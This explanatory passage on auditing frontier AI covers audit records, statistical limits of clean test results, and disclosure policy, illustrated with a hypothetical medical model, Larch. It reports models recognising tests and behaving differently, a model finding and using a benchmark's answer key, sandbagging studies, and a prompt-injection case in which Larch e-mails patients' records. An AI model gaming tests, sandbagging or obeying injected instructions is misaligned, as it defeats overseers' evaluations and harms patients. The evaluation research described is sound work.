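Financial auditors ask managers to sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have made all financial records available. The PCAOB treats such letters as evidence but not as a substitute for the auditor's own tests. According to PCAOB guidance, no materiality limit applies to the statement about records, so managers can't withhold records because the amounts are small.

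If managers refuse to sign the representation letter, the company can't get a clean opinion. Under the PCAOB standard on these letters, the auditor ordinarily declines to give any opinion or resigns, though a qualified opinion is sometimes appropriate. The auditor must also consider whether to still rely on the managers' other statements. If a client significantly restricts what the auditor can examine, the auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion.

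An executive at Larch's developer could sign a letter saying that the company has disclosed every model, test run and incident. The letter would be useful, because a sensible executive would ask around before signing, but it wouldn't replace the log of run 30. The auditor would probably qualify the opinion if one log were missing, and should decline to give an opinion if most of the spring's logs were missing.

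AI developers will often have better reasons than a furniture maker for withholding evidence. A good reason may show that the company isn't hiding a failure, but the auditor still can't draw a conclusion that depends on evidence they haven't seen.

### The auditor's own file

Someone may later need to check the auditor's work. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires a file that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, what it found and who reviewed the work. The file must include significant evidence against the conclusion and disagreements within the team. According to the SEC, a recent change cut the time for assembling the file from 45 days to 14. After that, the auditors can't delete anything, and they must record who made any addition, when and why. They must keep the file for seven years.

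An auditor in Illinois may struggle to meet this standard, because the developer can restrict note-taking and forbid copies. Accountants can record how they chose the invoices they inspected, such as every 40th invoice starting with number 452, instead of copying each one. Larch's auditor could similarly write down "every tenth attempt in run 31, starting with number 7", along with the hash of the log, without revealing any secrets. A second auditor could then visit the developer and read the same 200 attempts, provided that the developer still has the log.

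### What the report should contain

The table shows what a full report on Larch might contain and how much of it the Illinois Act requires.

| Part of the report | Example | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Larch and its filter, from 1 January to 31 October | The Act sets the subject of the audit |
| Exclusions | Versions that customers fine-tuned, for lack of time | No explicit requirement |
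| Criteria | The developer's safety framework, as of 3 February | The Act sets them, including compliance with the framework |
| Access granted | Test logs, minutes, computing records, 14 interviews | The "nature of the information reviewed" |
| Access refused | Training data, which the developer called a trade secret | No explicit requirement |
| Methods | Recounted run 31 and compared every filter change with the approvals | Required |
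| Findings | The card reports run 31 correctly; the auditor couldn't confirm that it reports every run; 13 filter changes lacked a second approval | Required, with an explanation of material deviations |
| Level of assurance | Moderate (AAL-2) | No explicit requirement |
| Date and conditions of validity | 20 November; valid while the weights, filter settings and tools stay the same | No explicit requirement |

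The most serious omission in Illinois's reporting requirements is that auditors don't have to disclose when they were refused access. An auditor who saw only half of what they asked for could list the documents they read without mentioning the rest. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require assessors of the largest developers to describe any material limits on their access. It would also require them to file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

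Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions. The auditor would record the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Readers could then see what the company disputed and how the auditor dealt with it.

### Who gets which version

Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the board and the relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

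That statement matters because in Illinois the developer publishes the summary and doesn't need the auditor's agreement. Larch's developer could truthfully write that the auditor "confirmed our published test result" and leave out run 30. A careful reader might find the problem in the redacted copy, unless the developer had blacked out that paragraph on security grounds.

The federal bill would make this harder for the largest developers. The assessor would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and federal officials could read the full report and its supporting materials on request. If they thought a redaction went too far, a senior Commerce official would have 30 days to review it. The Illinois Act's section on audits has no comparable procedure.

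### Paperwork, small firms and lawsuits

Writing reports takes time that engineers could spend fixing faults in a filter, and the Nimrod's safety case shows that a company can spend years on documents that miss the danger. Critics of the American documentation standard said it would increase the volume of paper without improving its quality. The PCAOB replied that auditors need not record every conversation or provisional conclusion, and a standard for developers should have the same limit. Software can write the bulkiest records, but people have to write up decisions and exceptions. A page should be enough for a committee to explain why it released a model, and a committee that can't do this may not have had a good reason.

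More worryingly, staff may start to write for the auditor. Minutes could become bland, and people could voice their disagreements only by phone. An auditor who reads 20 unanimous decisions in a row should interview the committee members separately about them.

Small financial firms often complain about the burden of audits. Bramwell (2026), in *GOP Lawmakers Go to Bat for Small Investment Brokers*, reports that two senior Republicans have drafted legislation to relieve small, privately held brokers of tough audit requirements. Frontier AI developers have a weak case for similar relief, because the federal AI bill would require yearly audits only of companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Three audits at $1 million each would come to at most 0.3% of that spending. Continuing assessment would apply only to companies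 with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. A hospital that uses Larch has a better case for relief, and might keep records only of its settings, incidents and exceptions.

The objection about lawsuits is the hardest to answer. If someone used Portuguese to get past Larch's filter and carried out an attack, the committee member's note complaining that the specialists had tested only English would help the victims' case. A company's lawyers may therefore advise staff not to write such notes. They have a point, because if someone dissents from each of 50 decisions and one goes wrong, a jury will hear only about the dissent from that decision.

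Records can also protect a developer. Illinois excuses a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, which is difficult to show without evidence of what the company knew at the time. The state's public-records exemption for audit papers helps less, because a court could still order the developer to produce its own copies. The federal bill would protect licensed assessors, but not the developers they assess, from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. With that protection, assessors could keep more candid records, but they would also have less reason to be careful.

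Legislators could encourage staff to report near misses by keeping those reports out of private lawsuits. But they should probably leave records of release decisions and dissent available to the courts, because victims would need them to show that the company had ignored a warning.

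## What tests show and how long results hold

An auditor with complete records can establish which tests Larch's developer ran and how they came out. The hospital will use Larch on letters nobody has tried it on, so the auditor must then judge what those results mean for the hospital, and a perfect score is the easiest result to misread.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers send Larch 299 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If it has a constant chance p of complying with any one request, the chance that it refuses n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, Larch would refuse all 299 only about 5% of the time, and with a higher rate even less often. Statisticians therefore say that 299 clean tests give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. To find the bound for any number of tests, set the chance of a clean run to 5%:

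(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A developer that wants a bound ten times lower needs ten times as many clean tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the numbers of tests in the table.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
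|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 10 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 10,000 |

The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses to compare models. The bound is a maximum, and the true number of failures may be zero. But a developer could truthfully report no failures in 3,000 tests and then release a model that fails a million times.

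Most public test sets are too small even for that. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get a perfect score on it 59% of the time.

The chance that the failure rate is below 1% depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before testing, so the bound does not by itself make that chance 95%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that an observer who starts from complete ignorance should give a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean tests leave an even chance of a failure in the next 3,000 uses, which a popular model can handle in seconds.

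### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that the scorer catches every failure, and that people will use the model the way the testers did. All three assumptions are doubtful in practice.

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. With 25 versions per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur would divide the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. Three thousand prompts then count as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. If the scorer also misses half the failures, the bound doubles to about 0.68%.

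A standard also has to define what counts as one test. A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that passes once may fail the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes sending the same prompts repeatedly to a small Google model. The model failed about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to remove the randomness. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's document on Claude 2, which reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts. The company had collected five answers to each prompt, and for one of the four, only about half the answers were bad. Readers can't work out the share of all answers that were bad, which is what matters to someone using the model.

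A change of use can make the bound irrelevant. Suppose testers gave Larch 3,000 letters about adults and found no wrong doses, and the hospital then starts using it on the children's ward, where doses depend on weight. The old tests give no upper bound on how often Larch gets children's doses wrong. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

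The calculation is least reliable for attackers, because they choose their requests. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past Larch's filter. Testers who try 3,000 wordings at random have a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it will use it every time and may post it online, and the filter will fail close to 100% of the time for everyone who copies it. The testers' bound is correct for random wordings, but it doesn't apply when people search for wordings that get through.

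### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before AI audits existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure on average.

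Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because testers first find the faults that cause errors most often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures to trust the repaired program. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can rarely demonstrate such high reliability.

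Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act slowly in use but that testers can run very fast. AI models partly fit this description, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million tests without a failure, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million, may be feasible if a computer can score the answers. But the most dangerous subjects tend to need expert scorers, and if an expert spends five minutes on each answer, the scoring would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

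In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to learn more from small tests. They measured the probability p that each prompt draws out a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did so once, and converted each p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so a tester can fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small set and extend it to estimate the scores of the riskiest prompts in a much larger set.

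One study used 900 test prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In the study's main comparison, however, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it can't anticipate new kinds of attack.

### Rules for tests

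Auditors have little official guidance on any of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency in early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that leaves out red-teaming, most questions about testing AI agents, and the interpretation of results. Auditors of frontier models probably need the most help with these subjects.

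An auditing standard should begin by specifying who chooses the tests. A developer that chooses them all can pick only tests its model passes, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to decide what to measure, how to measure it and what counts as success. Auditors should also repeat some of the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Assessors who repeat a test sometimes find that the developer ran it incorrectly or that a small change in wording changes the score. To repeat a test, they need full instructions and almost the same version of the model, which can be hard to obtain. Auditors also need tests of their own, because repeating a badly designed test reproduces its misleading result.

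The auditor's test items should stay secret from the developer, which might otherwise train its next model on them, even by accident. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on the items without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also hide a canary among the items, a string of characters that appears nowhere else. If a later model can complete the string, its developer has probably trained it on the test. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). But outsiders can't tell whether a secret test is any good. An oversight body could inspect the items, and auditors could publish old ones that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

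Testers also have to show that they tried hard enough, because a weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability can fail even when the model has it. Kaur recommends trying the same methods first on a model that certainly has the ability. Suppose a team of specialists gets past the safeguards of 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against Larch, the odds that Larch is safe improve ninefold. If the team instead got past 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure would improve the odds by only half. Each testing campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the specialists base each prompt on the answer to the last, so a developer that advertises 10,000 expert attempts may have run only five trials.

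The testers should attack both the version customers get and a version without safeguards, and report both results. If Larch answers 70% of dangerous questions without its filter and 0.6% with it, nearly all the protection comes from the filter, and the hospital should worry about anything that might switch it off. If Larch can't answer the questions even without the filter, a broken filter matters much less.

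Every test result needs an error bar. In the earlier example, the threshold was 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge. If Larch gets 36 of 200 questions right, or 18%, its true score could plausibly be between about 13% and 23%, so the auditor can't say it is below the threshold. Narrowing the margin to two points either way would take about 1,400 questions. At NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks with a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is. The statistical model often gave more precise error bars than the usual methods.

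Developers could report much of what readers need at no extra cost. But in a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result about harmful behaviour that included the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Even with all these rules, a problem would remain if models behaved differently when they recognised a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined how well models can recognise tests. It gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each to find out which kind the model thought it was. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model finds a random test transcript more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and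 Google did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues found that the scores depended partly on whose model had produced the real conversations, and they tried to correct for this. They measured only whether models can spot a test when asked. A model might do this well but never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks.

A model's written reasoning may not show auditors that it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes figures from Britain's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who searched only for remarks like "this may be a test" would have concluded that the newer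 model was less likely to recognize tests.

Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

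A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the requests seemed to come from AI company staff.

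A model that recognizes it is being tested can also get an inflated score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key.

A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly on a test. Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers told or trained to do it. To catch people who fake memory loss, psychologists use a test on which guessing would give a score of 50%. Someone who scores far below that must know the right answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this method to small language models told to underperform. It doesn't work well, because the models favoured answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. A model that always picks the first of four answers scores about 25%, the same as guessing.

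Auditors can at least measure how well they detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some to underperform on tests and others to serve as decoys, and a second team tried to tell them apart. A standard could require auditors to pass a similar exercise before they rely on a detection method.

### What recognition does to a conclusion

In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it schemes in no more than 10% of real use. If other evidence suggests that recognising a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result was well below the 10% limit.

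More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. If Larch behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3,000 clean results all reflect that one habit. They aren't independent trials, so the rule of three doesn't apply. This problem is more serious than the similar prompts described earlier, because no simple correction to the number of tests will fix it.

Some conclusions hold even if the model suspected it was being tested. If Larch wrote working attack code during a test, it can write attack code. A claim about how often it does so is weaker, but still useful if the auditor knows whether the test raises or lowers the rate. The weakest claim is that a behaviour the model could suppress, such as deception, stays below some limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues say auditors should leave such a claim undetermined if they have no way to compare tests with real use.

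Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors can use samples of real conversations to check whether their tests are realistic, and use the tests to look for dangers that haven't appeared yet.

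### When a result expires

Even a perfect test shows only what the system was like on the day of the test. Brundage and colleagues propose matching each check to how quickly the thing it examines changes.

| What the conclusion depends on | How it changes | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, general security | Over months or years | A thorough review once or twice a year |
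| Training runs, new releases, further training, serious incidents | On particular days | A review that the event triggers |
| Settings, the answers customers receive, how people use the model | At any hour | Automatic monitoring that raises an alert |

Suppose Larch's auditor finishes work on 20 November. To see whether outsiders could steal patients' data, the auditor gave Larch 3,000 referral letters, each containing hidden instructions to reveal another patient's records. Larch ignored the instructions in every letter, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1% for letters of that kind. On 20 December the developer lets Larch send e-mail so that it can arrange appointments, without changing the weights or the filter.

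In November, the worst Larch could have done was put another patient's details into a draft that a pharmacist would read. Now it could e-mail them to a stranger before anyone sees the draft. Larch had no e-mail during the original 3,000 tests, so those tests put no upper bound on how often this would happen. The auditor repeats 300 of the tests with e-mail switched on, and Larch sends the records in 6 of them. Someone who mailed the hospital 100 such letters could expect to receive about two patients' records.

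The November report said that its conclusions held only while the weights, filter settings and tools stayed the same, so this result lapsed on 20 December. The hospital therefore knew to leave e-mail off until the auditor had repeated the tests. If it had waited for the next yearly audit, it would have relied for 11 months on a result that no longer applied. E-mail doesn't affect some of the other November findings, such as who can copy the weights, so those still hold.

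Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors don't yet agree on which changes are big enough to void a result. If every change voided it, developers might delay useful repairs. A short set of repeat tests after each small change is a reasonable compromise, but it detects only large effects. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A standard should therefore automatically void the affected results when a model gains a new tool, data source or group of users, and reserve short repeat tests for minor changes.

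*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) goes further and proposes treating auditing mainly as continuous statistical monitoring of whether a system in use breaks set limits. This suits a system whose users and data keep changing. But someone has to define the limits in measurable terms, which is harder for safety than for a hiring ratio, and it may take months to learn whether an answer was right. The alarms also need careful tuning, because a monitor with a 5% daily chance of a false alarm would raise about 18 a year, and staff might learn to ignore it.

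### Tests that lag behind models

Sceptics doubt that auditors can keep up with new models. Chiodo says test environments "cannot be trusted alone", and Steinhardt told Krywko that researchers don't really know how to deal with models that adapt to their audience without showing it. New models recognise tests better than old ones, and the guidance published in July 2026 still leaves out much of what is specific to testing agents. By the time auditors agree on a method, it may suit only the previous year's models. A clean report could then do harm, because the hospital would trust Larch more than the evidence justified.

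Kaur answers that a test can be informative without settling everything, provided that the tester states what it can establish. When small drug trials failed to reveal dangerous side effects, medical regulators began to require trials large enough to support the claims that companies wanted to make. For an AI model, a run of 520 independent prompts without a failure favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, which has an interest in the value of testing, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

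The sceptics are right that a clean result shows very little about rare catastrophes or behaviour that a model could hide. Their case is much weaker for common mistakes, such as wrong doses, and for failures that testers find, which remain real even if the method is out of date. Larch's auditor could write that Larch never revealed another patient's records in 3,000 tests in November, which were run without e-mail and used letters that Larch might have recognised as tests. The auditor would add that this doesn't cover attackers who adapt their letters, or any version with new tools. The hospital could use that conclusion to decide which features to switch on and when to ask for another test.

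## How publication affects trust

Even a carefully worded test result helps the hospital only if its managers see it and weigh it correctly. They may rely too heavily on Larch after reading that it never revealed another patient's records in 3,000 tests, or turn down a useful product after reading only that specialists got past Larch's filter.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is willingness to rely on someone or something, and trustworthiness is how far that reliance is deserved. A hospital can trust a poor model because of a polished system card, or distrust a good one because of a scandal at another company. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with actual reliability.

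Suppose an AI model called Larch gets a dose wrong in 1 letter in 2,000 and a rival called Alder in 1 in 200. Over 40,000 letters a year, Larch makes 20 of these mistakes and Alder makes 200. If a pharmacist takes three minutes to check a letter, checking them all takes 2,000 hours, which is 100 hours for each of Larch's mistakes and 10 for each of Alder's. The hospital might sensibly check every letter from Alder but only the riskiest ones from Larch. An advertising campaign that made managers trust both models completely would therefore harm patients, while an accurate report on Alder would protect them by reducing trust in it.

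### The public, customers and regulators

Developers can disclose information to everyone, only to customers or only to regulators, and each group can do different things with it.

| Audience | What Larch's developer might disclose | What the audience can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety framework, system card, summaries of incidents | Compare developers, find contradictions, demand changes | Attackers read it too |
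| Customers | Error rates on medical records, planned changes, faults in their version | Switch off a feature, add checks, buy elsewhere | Small customers can't insist on answers |
| Regulators | Risks of unreleased models, full incident reports | Ask questions, investigate, seek penalties | Outsiders can't tell whether the regulators act |

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers often favour public disclosure. They reason that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm, while governments have limited staff. They accept that some information should go only to a government agency or an approved auditor.

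Soder and Oueslati (2025) point out in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that customers' ability to protect themselves by refusing to buy depends on their size. A car manufacturer can usually make its suppliers obtain certificates, but a European start-up often has to accept a large AI company's terms or go without. A single hospital is probably in a similar position to the start-up.

Regulators can receive confidential information, such as the summaries of internal models' risks that developers must send to California. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate those risks if no outsider can check them. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their written statements could be used against them if the truth came out later. This argument is reasonable for risks that eventually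 cause visible harm, but less reassuring for an internal model that nobody outside the company ever examines.

### Why publication may not be enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't give people well-calibrated trust in frontier AI. Their argument rests on three premises.

Some important facts about an AI system should stay secret. If Larch's developer published the exact wording that gets past its filter, attackers would use it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make weapons. They expect secret information to matter more over time, partly because companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use. This doesn't justify withholding everything, since a developer can say how many tests it ran without helping anyone attack the model.

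The second premise is that most readers can't interpret what is left. Few hospital managers would know how to judge a result of 12 successful attacks in 2,000 attempts. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that companies must give them.

Only a few people need to understand a published document if they can warn everyone else, as financial journalists do with company accounts. But experts often can't check the facts from outside. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a document without ever repeating it, so questioning the model may not reveal whether the document was in its training data. Questioning also can't show whether the people in the data gave their consent.

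The third premise is that publishers select what they publish. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while its public statements stressed uncertainty. They describe a similar pattern at ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Laws against false statements would have made some of this riskier, but a company can still mislead people by choosing which true statements to publish. Larch's developer did so when it published run 31 and left out run 30.

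If all three premises hold for a claim, a careful developer and a careless one can publish similar documents, and readers have no good reason to trust one more than the other. The argument is weaker for claims anyone can check, such as whether a developer has a framework. For other claims, an auditor can see what the developer keeps secret, understand the tests and decide what to examine. An audit only reduces the problem, though, because readers must then trust the auditor and, in Illinois, the developer redacts the public copy of the report.

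### The case for disclosure first

California chose to start with disclosure. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report (Bommasani et al.) shaped SB 53, the disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes the dilemma behind it. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Disclosure gives them evidence for writing better rules later.

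A publication requirement is easier to pass than stricter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. Before California's SB 53 took effect, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji said that the companies it covers were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Compliance was therefore cheap, but the law probably changed little at first.

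Disclosure can also help make audits possible by giving auditors the criteria they need, since outsiders cannot accuse a developer of breaking a promise it has not published.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but objects that a company could comply by publishing a framework that says it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The company could also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of the framework. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes the related criticism that the law gets companies to disclose their intentions when the public needs verified compliance.

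Bommasani and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they wrote that transparency is often insufficient and needs independent verification. The disagreement is about how soon verification should follow disclosure. Starting with disclosure seems reasonable if the law also sets a date for verification. Illinois has set a date, while California has made rules for auditors without requiring developers to hire one.

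### Restaurants, surgeons and websites

Other fields have tried both disclosure and certificates for decades, with mixed results.

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants cards with hygiene grades of A, B or C to display in their windows. County inspectors had already been scoring the restaurants, but few diners saw the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change, using differences in when cities within the county adopted the cards. Scores rose by about 5%. Revenue rose by nearly 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

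The finding that restaurant grade cards reduced foodborne illness has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. The researchers also found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The cards did affect where people ate, but there is no longer good evidence that they made people healthier.

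Report cards on surgeons did harm, at least at first. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish the death rates of heart bypass patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared these two states with others, using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards appeared, patients who had the operation were healthier than earlier patients had been, by about 4% to 5% on the study's measure of illness. Surgeons and hospitals had apparently become less willing to operate on the sickest people, whose deaths might raise their published rates. The report cards adjusted for patients' health, but doctors know things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out.

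Patients became better matched to hospitals, with sicker ones more likely to go to teaching hospitals. But costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients worse off in the short run. Over a longer period, hospitals might have used the figures to improve.

An AI developer could react to a published error rate in the same way. If Larch's developer had to publish how often the model gets doses wrong, it might stop selling to children's hospitals, where dosing is harder. The published error rate would fall even though the model was no better, and those hospitals might turn to something worse. An audit report should therefore describe the cases behind each figure and note which customers the developer has turned away.

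When certification is voluntary, it can attract less trustworthy companies. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Edelman matched lists of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites (5.4% compared with 2.5%).

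The likely explanation is that dubious sites had more to gain from the seal, and TRUSTe didn't check applicants thoroughly enough to keep them out. Sites certified by a stricter rival, BBBOnline, did better. Most sites with a TRUSTe seal were still safe, and the seal may not have made any site worse. The study gives strong reason to doubt a voluntary AI certificate that is cheap and easy to get. Requiring every developer to undergo an audit would prevent bad ones from seeking certification more often than good ones, but a lax audit would still pass the bad ones.

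### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best long-running measure of disclosure by AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. They give a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it adequately discloses about how it builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
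|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by 7 companies; the researchers' own searches for the other 6 |

Part of the rise in 2024 came from the new method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the companies used their reports to publish previously unreleased information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. This is a real gain in transparency, and it suggests that companies will sometimes disclose more just because someone asks and publishes the scores.

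The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed many of the questions and made others stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly 8 of the 17 points lost.

Some companies became more secretive. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

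IBM scored 95 in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle group, which averaged 36. IBM sells mainly to businesses and isn't racing to build the most capable models, so it may have fewer secrets to protect. Still, its score shows that a company can publish much of what others withhold. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

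The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company can earn a point by disclosing a bad practice, and the researchers don't check its disclosures against its records. A hospital could use the index to learn which developer will answer more of its questions, but it would need other evidence to decide which model to use on its wards.

### A year of SB 53

SB 53 has given outsiders more documents to read, but developers can change the commitments in them without making the changes clear. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, using the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. For each important change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

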